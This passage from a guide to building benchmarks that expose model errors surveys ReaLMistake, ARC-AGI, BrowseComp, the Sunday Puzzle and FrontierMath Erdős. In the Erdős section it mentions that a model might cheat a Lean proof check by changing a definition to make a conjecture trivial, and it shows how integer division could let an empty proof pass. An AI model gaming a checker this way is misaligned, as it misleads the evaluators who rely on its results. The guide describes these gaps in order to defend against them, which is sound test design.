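| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 59.5 | 11.9 | 12.6 |

When these three models reported an error, they were right about three-quarters of the time or more, but they missed most errors. Some weaker models had higher recall because they reported errors more often, including in correct responses. None of the 12 models reached an F1 above 71% on GPT-4's responses. A program that marked every response as wrong would have scored about 77%, because most of the responses contained errors. F1 is therefore a poor measure on a set like this unless precision and recall appear beside it.

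A detector can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Kamoi and colleagues printed what five models wrote about GPT-4's response on Mick Adams. Four correctly reported an error, but all five repeated the mistake they were supposed to find, which was GPT-4's claim that the evidence confirmed his birthplace.

Newer models are probably much better at detecting errors, though the evidence comes from similar tests, not ReaLMistake itself. One such test, BIG-Bench Mistake, asks a model to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compared GPT-4 with OpenAI's o3 on the five BIG-Bench Mistake tasks. GPT-4 scored 17.1% on matching brackets and 44.0% on multistep arithmetic, while o3 scored 88.7% and 91.0%. The smallest gains were on word sorting, from 35.0% to 64.3%, and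 on tracking objects that change places, from 62.3% to 92.0%. ReaLMistake was designed to avoid artificial tasks like these, so the gain may be smaller on realistic errors.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) is closer to the task of checking claims against evidence. The researchers planted errors in the material that models used to answer questions, and had GPT, Grok and Gemini models judge the answers. When an answer repeated a planted error, the judges caught it 84.6% of the time. In 2024, GPT-4 caught about one error in ten on the claims task. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a planted error may be easier to spot than one a model makes on its own.

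### Puzzles that need no training

ReaLMistake needs people who can check a response. A program checks the answers to the ARC-AGI puzzles, so people only have to show that the task is possible.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red, for example. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and counting.

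The puzzles were easy for the two people who tested the private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that they scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every puzzle. Models did badly for years, scoring below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In that year's competition, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, the best entry reached 53.5%.

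The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first set. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of them, at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq built a harness that made the model improve its solutions over several rounds. With this harness, it solved 54%, at $31 per puzzle.

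Some of the progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the puzzles do. The format was already familiar to the model, although the hidden puzzles were new to it. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles in this format, then train on the solutions.

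### Calibrating games on the public

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and then use both to copy a pattern. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

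The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers made sure people could solve the games. They recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and tested 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, once each and without instructions. Participants played for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. For games that failed this test, the designers watched recordings to see where players got stuck, then revised or dropped the game.

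The designers also had a program play at random for a million moves. They rejected a game if the program cleared any level after the first, because a model could then succeed by luck.

An earlier trial had attracted over 1,200 online players, but ARC Prize could not use their results as a baseline. It wanted to measure how people handle a game they have never seen, and some of these players might have played anonymously before logging in. In the controlled sessions, some participants skipped quickly from game to game looking for easy ones, apparently to earn more of the $5 bonuses, so the designers excluded their results.

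A game can count as "solvable by people" even if most people fail it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who played one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. Overall, 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, and on 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players succeeded. The two-person rule is lenient. If only one person in ten could solve a game, two or more out of ten players would complete it about 26% of the time. People can solve the games that pass this rule without training, which is enough for a comparison with models. A designer who wants tasks that any annotator can do needs a stricter rule, such as eight successes in ten.

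The score depends on how many moves the model needs. If the typical person completes level $l$ in $h_l$ moves and the model needs $a_l$, the score for the level is

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many moves as a person to complete a level gets 25%, one that needs ten times as many gets 1%, and one that doesn't complete the level gets zero. The score for a game is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A model can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. The foundation at first compared models with the second-best player on each level. In April it switched to the median player, because one lucky early choice could set a standard that even a good player could not match.

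### From below 1% to 99.9%

The best model at the release of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The scoring rule understates what models achieve, because it gives little credit for slow progress and early levels. Even so, a model that completed only the first level of every six-level game, at a person's pace, would have scored 4.8%.

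The foundation studied 160 recordings to find out why the two models failed. Most often, they identified what a key did but did not work out how to use it to win. In the game with the bucket, Opus 4.7 discovered both the rotation and the paint within six moves but never combined them. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes a model completed a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked, then failed the next level because it applied the same theory.

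By September these weaknesses had largely disappeared. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. With the second harness and the highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The table gives its percentage scores on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

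| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

### What the harness changes

In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The provider's harness saves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. At high effort, the scores under the two harnesses differ by 45 points.

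One plausible reading of this difference is that the standard harness underestimates the model, because it takes away most of the model's memory. The people in the study could remember everything they had tried, so 99.9% would be the fairer comparison. The table supports this reading. When Astra kept its reasoning, it solved almost everything at any level of effort, so the games themselves were no longer hard for it.

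The other reading is that 62.7% reflects a real weakness, which the provider's harness masks. ARC Prize expects a truly general AI to manage with its own notes. It also wants to compare all models under the same conditions, but each developer's memory system works differently, and outsiders can't see what it contains. A score obtained with such a system measures the model and the software together.

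Most errors that models now make in the standard harness are failures of note-taking. These errors are useful for studying how models keep track of long tasks, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can learn a new game. Users whose software saves the model's reasoning will rarely see them.

A harness can also contain a solution to the test. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code on the record of its moves. They developed it on three of the public games. On a version of one game outside those three, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to new games, and it left these results off its official leaderboard. This objection applies less to OpenAI's memory features, because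 OpenAI designed them for general use.

The foundation also took the 97.1% as proof that models could read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disputes this and argues that the scores depend more on perception than on planning. People see a coloured picture, while a model may have to work from thousands of numbers. The Duke result can't show which view is right, because code that processes the record of past grids may help a model read them as well as plan.

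The comparison with people has three further caveats. The score counts moves but not thinking, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while a participant cost about $13 plus any bonus. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games since March, although the private games are deliberately different from the public ones. Outside researchers can't easily investigate this because they have access only to the 25 public games, which is why *Schema* (2026), for example, tests its method on those.

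### Running a pilot

Published lists of weaknesses describe older models, so a designer can't rely on them. A small pilot with current models takes little work compared with building a full dataset. For each suspected weakness, the designer writes about 30 items, runs them on the best available models and has people check every response.

Thirty items are enough to rule out a poor idea. If a model fails 15 of them, its true failure rate is probably between about a third and two-thirds. If it fails none, the rate is probably below 10%, and the designer should look for another weakness. The pilot also shows what each error will cost. If checking a response takes $t$ minutes and a share $e$ of the responses contain errors, each error costs

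$$\frac{t}{e}$$

minutes of an annotator's time. At ReaLMistake's six minutes per response and an error rate of 62%, this is about ten minutes. With a model that fails 5% of the time, it would be two hours. Keeping only the failed items would make the set look harder, but it would also concentrate any mistakes in the answer key.

People who did not write the items should then attempt them with the same instructions and tools as the model. If the final task is to check responses, as in ReaLMistake, the designer should test people on checking, not solving. Two people should label each response separately, and the designer should look at every disagreement before writing more items. The Marla item would probably have failed this test, since two careful readers could disagree about the list of number types.

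The designer should also run the pilot in at least two harnesses, including the one that users have. If the errors disappear when the model can search the web, run code or keep its reasoning, the weakness comes from the test conditions. It may still be worth studying, but the designer should report the harness with the results. The designer should then repeat the pilot just before collecting the main set of responses. In a year-long project on ARC-AGI-3 that started in March 2026, the gap between people and models would have disappeared halfway through.

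### Gaps that remained in 2026

In the most recent tests, models still did worse than people on some tasks, although most of those tests used models that have since been replaced by newer ones. One such task is marking students' work. *RealMath-Eval* (June 2026) had models grade real students' answers to maths problems. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the human mark by two points or more on 28.7% of answers, and the best model's did on 26.3%. The paper also had people mark 50 of the answers blind, and concluded that disagreement between people could not fully explain the gap. But 41% of Gemini's large disagreements were about how severely to punish an error. After a calculation mistake, Gemini often gave partial credit that the answer had not earned, while the human markers applied the rubric strictly. In many of these cases Gemini may have detected the mistake but not applied the rubric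 properly, so the gap in finding errors could be smaller than these figures suggest.

Models also have trouble noticing that something is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an image and a flawed chain of reasoning about it. The models detected 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. People found omissions hardest too, so this task doesn't yet meet the condition that people can do it. Giving annotators a list of requirements could help, because they could check for each item instead of having to notice unprompted that one is missing.

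The most recent evidence of gaps between people and models comes from long professional projects. In November 2026, the best model failed more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff's work. Evaluators can confirm many of these failures, but doing the work requires a professional. There is now little evidence of large gaps on short tasks that anyone can do. In March, ARC Prize had called ARC-AGI-3 the only unsaturated test of general agentic intelligence. After Astra's result, it said it was considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Few people could do either kind of task without training.

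## How to build tasks that are hard to solve but quick to check

Few short tasks remain that people can do and the best models can't. A designer can instead choose tasks that people may be unable to do, as long as they can check the result. This works when checking an answer takes much less effort than finding it, which researchers call verification asymmetry. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but anyone can quickly try out. Other tasks lack this asymmetry. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

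### Sudoku, factoring and NP

In a Sudoku, the solver fills a grid of 81 cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Finding the digits can take an hour. To check a finished grid, a person looks for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes and compares the grid with the digits printed in the puzzle.

Factoring is also harder to do than to check. Finding the prime factors of 64,507 by trying the primes in order takes 54 divisions, the last of them by 251, but checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 251 × 257. The gap widens as the numbers get longer. For a product of two 300-digit primes, no published method would finish in a lifetime on an ordinary computer, but the multiplication takes a fraction of a second.

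Computer scientists describe such problems with a class of yes-or-no questions called NP. A question belongs to NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, with a finished grid as the evidence. So is "Does 64,507 have a factor between 2 and 253?", with 251 as the evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. Being in NP doesn't make a particular question hard, because NP describes how the work grows as questions get longer. An ordinary computer can solve a standard Sudoku in well under a second, and so can a model that runs code.

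Even when a solution is quick to check, there may be no quick way to confirm that a problem has no solution or only one. If a model replies that a Sudoku has no solution, anyone who has one can refute the claim at once, but if the model is right, there may be no short way to confirm it. Similarly, a second solution proves that the first isn't the only one, but proving that there is no second solution generally requires ruling out every other way of filling the grid. Factoring avoids this problem because every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorization. Few tasks come with such a guarantee, so an answer that differs from the key may still be right.

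### Search questions written backwards

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025 with Wei as lead author, applies the idea to web research with 1,266 questions that have short answers. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started from a known fact, which became the answer, and added clues until no other answer fitted. They confirmed that neither up to five simple searches nor the models of the time found the answer. If another person could find it within ten minutes, they made the question harder.

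For example, a question might ask for a novel published in 1994 whose author trained as a vet, whose narrator keeps a lighthouse and whose publisher went bankrupt soon afterward. The solver may have to look through hundreds of books, but a checker who has the title only needs to look up four facts.

The writer knows that the chosen novel fits the clues but has not checked all the others. If there are $N$ candidates, and clue $i$ fits a share $q_i$ of them independently of the other clues, the expected number that fit all $k$ clues by accident is about

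$$N q_1 q_2 \cdots q_k$$

If each clue fits one in 50 of 200,000 novels and the clues are independent, three clues leave an average of 1.6 accidental matches and four leave 0.03. Real clues are rarely independent, so the true number can be higher. For example, small publishers may be more likely both to accept unusual narrators and to go bankrupt.

The clues can also form a chain. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) contains 300 Korean questions. Of these, 140 ask for the one thing that satisfies several separate clues, as in the novel example. In the other 160, the solver must find one piece of information before they can search for the next. A checker can follow such a chain if the writer has recorded each step.

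OpenAI also had people attempt the questions, with nobody working on questions they had written. They gave up on about 71% after two hours of searching. About 14% of their answers to the rest disagreed with the key. Some of those answers were probably wrong, and others may have been valid too.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, searches directly for second answers. Several language models suggest a large pool of candidates, and people check whether any candidate besides the intended one satisfies every clue. If one does, the makers remove the question. This can reveal a second answer but can't prove that none exists, because all the models may miss the same candidate.

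Scores on BrowseComp rose quickly. The table combines 2025 results from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, June results from R&D World (2026), and the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Date | System | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5 |
| 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0 |
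| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 |

The three September scores lie within 1.1 points of each other, about one standard error, so BrowseComp no longer separates these models. Astra's answers still differ from the key on about 108 questions, but someone would have to check how many of those answers are actually wrong.

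High scores don't necessarily mean that models are good at searching. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts without web access. It may have seen the answers in training or know enough to guess them. With web access, the models based more than half of their search queries on their own ideas rather than on something they had found. This is a sensible strategy because the answers are quick to check, so a model can guess one and then look up whether it fits.

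Six models averaged 26.1% without search, but only 6.2% when they searched a collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but weren't, so part of the drop may have happened only because such documents mislead models. The researchers also wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on these questions without search. With search, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort on both tests.

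### Puzzles with obvious answers

Search questions still require a checker to look things up, but many word puzzles can be checked with only the puzzle and the answer. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) collects 594 puzzles from 13 years of the Sunday Puzzle, a quiz on the American radio network NPR. In one, the solver must name a seven-letter food and move its first letter to the fifth position to make two words with the same meaning. The answer is "brisket", which becomes "risk" and "bet", and even someone who would never have thought of it can see at once that it is right.

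In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 solved 61% of the puzzles, o3-mini 48% at its highest setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45% with extended reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 36%. Their mistakes were easy to spot. One puzzle asks for an eight-letter word of three syllables that has the letter I in each syllable but no "I" sound. The correct answer is "daiquiri". R1 answered "queueing", which has only one I, after calling that answer a stretch in its reasoning. R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 puzzles, and usually then gave an answer.

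Models could often recognise answers they had failed to find. Wu and colleagues took 69 puzzles that o1 had solved at least once and R1 never had, and showed R1 a right and a wrong response to each. R1 chose the right one 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing between two responses is easier than judging one alone, especially if the wrong response includes an admission that it breaks a rule. Even so, the result suggests that R1 mainly struggled to find the right word. More attempts help with that, and with ten per puzzle, R1 matched o1's accuracy.

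The radio show provides only a rough human baseline. The two puzzles just described are typical of those that a few hundred listeners solve, but nobody knows how many tried. *The Shared Word* (2026) measured the human solving rate for 200 Dutch word puzzles. Seven native speakers who divided the set among them solved 51.5%. Two others who each attempted every puzzle solved 49.5% and 61%, and nobody solved 43 of them. People who fail a puzzle can still check its answer, so a low solving rate doesn't rule out a reliable label.

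The most common fault is again a second valid answer. Wu and colleagues left out puzzles with many solutions, including one for which listeners had sent in 1,500 correct answers. *The Shared Word* filtered its clues by hand but still missed seven puzzles with alternative answers, which it found only when studying the errors. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) wrote 39 new puzzles in the style of the radio show and kept only 19, because the others were ambiguous or too easy.

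Errors in the answer key are easier to catch in the Sunday Puzzle than in an expert test. In one puzzle, solvers must name a well-known US city whose name and state together have 13 letters, all different. The key lists Casper, Wyoming, which fits, but also Bucksport, Maine; Lynchburg, Texas; and Big Flats, New York. Anyone can count the letters and see that the last three have 14, 14 and 15.

The grading program checked whether each response contained every phrase in the answer key. This kind of check can pass a response that mentions the right word and then rejects it. Applied literally to the city puzzle, it would also fail a response that gives only Casper. A person would make neither mistake, so it is worth having someone read the responses even when the answers are single words.

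These scores are almost two years old, and current models probably solve many more of the puzzles. The set is still a good example of a task whose errors anyone can confirm, but a designer would need to run a new pilot to learn whether today's models still make those errors.

### Items generated from a hidden solution

A program can produce as many puzzles as a designer wants if it starts from the solution. In this example, it first picks a random speaking order for five people at a meeting:

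Omar, Kim, Eva, Dana, Ivo

It then writes clues that are true of this order and hides the order from the solver:

1. Eva speaks third.
2. Kim speaks immediately after Omar.
3. Dana speaks before Ivo.

The model has to give an order that fits the clues. Checking an order takes a few seconds. If a model answers "Omar, Kim, Eva, Ivo, Dana", anyone can see that it breaks the third clue. The program didn't have to solve the puzzle, because it chose the answer before it wrote the question.

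But the puzzle has another answer. Omar and Kim can also take the last two places:

Dana, Ivo, Eva, Omar, Kim

This order satisfies all three clues. A grader that compares responses with the hidden order would mark it wrong, and the researcher would record an error that the model never made. The researcher can anticipate this problem with the formula from the search questions. Five people can speak in 120 orders. The first two clues each fit one order in five, and the third fits one in two. About 2.4 orders should therefore fit all three clues, and the actual number is two.

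One remedy is to add clues until only one order is left. For five speakers, a program can try all 120 orders and find that adding the clue "Omar speaks before Dana" leaves only the hidden order. Ten speakers have about 3.6 million orders, which a program can still try quickly, but 15 have about 1.3 trillion. For larger puzzles, the designer can use a solver, a program that uses the clues to rule out many orders at once, to look for a second answer, though this may take too long in the worst case.

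Another remedy is to accept any order that satisfies the clues. The grader then doesn't need the hidden order, and the solution doesn't have to be unique. This works only if the response includes enough of the order to check against the clues. If the question asked only who speaks last, both "Ivo" and "Kim" would be right, but a grader with "Ivo" in its key would reject "Kim". A full order takes slightly longer to check, but it can reveal that more than one order fits the clues.

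The designer can adjust the difficulty by changing the number of speakers and clues. The work of checking an answer grows roughly in proportion to the number of clues, while the number of possible orders grows much faster. If current models solve every puzzle with 10 speakers, the program can generate puzzles with 20. Testing a model on puzzles of several sizes also shows where it begins to fail, which a test of one fixed size can't do.

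Size is only a rough measure of difficulty. A puzzle with 20 speakers is trivial if the clues give each person's place, and adding clues can make a puzzle easier by leaving fewer choices. Size may also make little difference to a model that can run code, as with computed questions about long texts. Without code, a model may fail on a large puzzle because it loses track of a long list or reaches its token limit before it finishes reasoning, so the designer should find out why it fails before reporting a weakness in logic.

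The generator can also reveal the answer. If it always writes the clues in the order of the hidden answer, a model can learn this pattern and answer without solving the puzzle. Shuffling the clues and names removes that hint, but there may be others that nobody has noticed.

### Open problems with machine-checked proofs

A task designer doesn't always need to know the answer in advance. An open mathematical problem has no answer key, but a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

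*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark built this way from problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom runs a website that lists these problems, and 652 were open when he made his selection in August 2026. He chose those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and required that a solution to any of them be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures, and a model solves one by proving or disproving it. Bloom calls the choice personal and subjective, and it favours the fields that he and Erdős liked.

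Letting a model disprove a conjecture fixes a weakness of other benchmarks of open problems, which ask for an object such as a graph or a formula and test it with a program. If no such object exists, the task has no solution, and a model gets no credit for finding that out. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems in one such set are unsolvable. A Lean task is unsolvable only if neither the conjecture nor its negation follows from the axioms that Lean uses.

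A model might also try to cheat, for instance by changing a definition to make the conjecture trivial. The benchmark uses a checker called Comparator, which keeps its own copy of the problem. It accepts a proof only if the proof establishes exactly the statement in that copy, uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and passes Lean's kernel check in a separate environment.

Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could run code and read a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but had no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, for $218 and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none.

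Astra in fact had a larger budget than the others. OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half the real ones. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a disproof of problem 1 that cost $405.

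They also ran more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. These attempts don't count towards its score, but they show how much the outcome varies. The table includes the solutions from the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
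| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts together cost over $220,000. They included 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, and none of those succeeded.

Problem 1 is to find how small the largest number in a set of $n$ whole numbers can be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. Powers of two work, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are a valid set of four, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, but Astra showed that there is no such fraction.

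Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none, but this is weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of them. If two models were equally good and exactly one of them solved each problem, a given model would solve both a quarter of the time. Astra's repeated attempts make it clear that its success on problems 74 and 126 wasn't luck, but the other models had only one attempt at each.

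Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as already solved by October 29. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which released over 700 proofs from an internal model on October 6. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, so it isn't a benchmark score of 25%. It does show that a low score under a fixed budget is weak evidence of what the strongest internal models can do.

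### What the proof checker leaves to people

Once Lean accepts a proof, people only need to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. This is far less work than checking the proof's steps, but it still takes someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

One of the 68 problems, the Erdős–Straus conjecture, shows how a small slip could ruin an item. It states that for every whole number $n$ above 2 there are positive whole numbers $x<y<z$ such that

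$$\frac{4}{n} = \frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{z}$$

When Lean divides whole numbers, it drops the remainder, so 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 all equal 0, and so does 4/n for any n above 4. If someone forgot to tell Lean to use fractions, a model could "prove" the conjecture for all those n by choosing 2, 3 and 4, and for n = 3 and n = 4 by choosing 1, 2 and 3. Lean would accept the proof even though it doesn't solve the original problem.

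A word can also have more than one precise meaning. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which a program worked on another Erdős problem, whose statement mentions the "density" of a set. The program disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved it under another. The problem is still open under a third definition, and all three are reasonable readings.

Volunteers and researchers had already written 50 of the benchmark's 68 statements in Lean for a public library. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warned that these 18 might contain errors and said that Epoch AI was looking for more experts to review them.

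Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it. As Epoch AI notes, an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, about distances between points, with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code. The written proof could cite a deep theorem, but Lean's library did not contain that theorem, so the Lean version had to include a proof of it. A model on a $300 budget may find the right argument and still fail because it can't afford to write it in Lean.

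Without Lean, people have to read the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which 30 expert referees reviewed 39 solutions to unpublished research problems, with two or three referees for each. The referees could judge originality and clarity as well as correctness, and ask for corrections instead of rejecting a flawed proof. But they would have to repeat this work for every new model.

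A machine-checked benchmark has a further drawback for someone who collects mistakes. In the benchmark run, every failed attempt ran out of budget without producing a verified proof. That result doesn't show whether the model had a wrong idea, had no idea, or got stuck on the Lean code. An expert would have to read the model's notes to find out, so the check would no longer be quick.

### Why an easy check may shorten a test's life

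Wei argues that AI will learn to solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, because the check can also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A developer can run a check millions of times if it takes little compute.

Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for this: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Karpathy similarly argues that a model can in effect practise a task whose results a program can verify.

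Designers often make a task easier to check than to solve. Wei points out that with an answer key or a good set of software tests, they can do much of the checking work before anyone attempts the task. A key that saves annotators time also saves developers from judging each attempt in training.

An automatic check is useful for training only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts is

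$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average, a developer who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. At $300 per attempt, this would cost $300,000 for a single Erdős problem. It makes more sense to train on easier theorems, which the same Lean checker can verify, and hope the skill carries over.

There is evidence that reasoning skills carry over from one subject to another. On the Sunday Puzzle, R1 scored 36%, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45% with extended reasoning and 18% without. According to Wu and colleagues, developers had trained these models to reason about mathematics and code, not word puzzles. So a designer can't keep a test hard just by choosing a subject that nobody trains on.

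BrowseComp and ARC-AGI-3, which are also quick to check, went from hard to nearly solved within a year and a half. The Erdős problems fit this pattern less well. Their check is fully automatic, but four of five models solved none of them, and most were still open at the end of October.

Wei's argument is hard to test because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and anyone can say that an unsolved task isn't possible yet. Wei also cites the many benchmarks that AI has solved, but notes that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. With so few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, this history can't show that AI solved the others because they were easy to verify.

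Slow human checks have not stopped progress either. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply even though people have to inspect each project. Models did much worse at predicting which research proposals experts prefer, but experts often disagree about these. Giving up easy checks to make a test last longer might gain little time and lose reliable labels.

Designers would do better to ask how many similar tasks a developer could produce for practice. A public generator of speaking-order puzzles can produce millions, each with an automatic grader, while the radio show supplies about 50 puzzles a year. People can check both kinds quickly, but models will probably stop making errors on the generated ones sooner.

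## How to select hard questions without selecting wrong answer keys

Many of the questions a designer drafts will be easy for the best models. The usual remedy is adversarial filtering, which means testing models on the drafts and keeping only the questions they get wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the key is wrong, so the filter keeps faulty questions along with hard ones. Faulty questions make up a larger share of the set when the models used for filtering are better.

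### How the filter works

Adversarial filtering usually has four steps:

1. Writers draft questions and record an answer key for each.
2. One or more models answer every draft, and a program or another model compares their answers with the key.
3. The designer discards the questions that the models answered correctly.
4. People review the rest, and the designer publishes the ones they approve.

The method guarantees headroom at release, because the models used as the filter will score close to zero. It also saves annotators time, because they don't have to review questions the models have already solved.

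Suppose that writers draft 1,000 questions and that 5% are faulty, meaning that the key is wrong or the question has no single right answer. A model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly fails 95 of those 950. It also fails all 50 faulty ones, because it never gives the answer in the key. That leaves 145 questions, and about a third of them are faulty. In general, if a share $w$ of the drafts is faulty and the model's accuracy on sound questions is $a$, the faulty share after filtering is

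$$\frac{w}{w + (1-w)(1-a)}$$

The last column of the table adds reviewers who find 80% of the faulty questions and never reject a sound one.

| Model's accuracy | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share | Faulty share after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% | 51% |

The same reviewers who produce a fairly clean set with a weak model would produce a useless one with a strong model. If the model is 99% accurate, they would have to find 99% of the faulty questions to bring the faulty share down to 5%.

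These figures assume that a model never matches a wrong key. It sometimes will, by chance or because it makes the same mistake as the writer, and the filter then discards the question. The figures also assume that writers make mistakes equally often on easy and hard questions. If they make more on hard ones, fewer of the hard questions are sound, and the faulty share is higher than the table shows. Even if only 2% of the drafts are faulty, the faulty share at 99% accuracy is still 67%.

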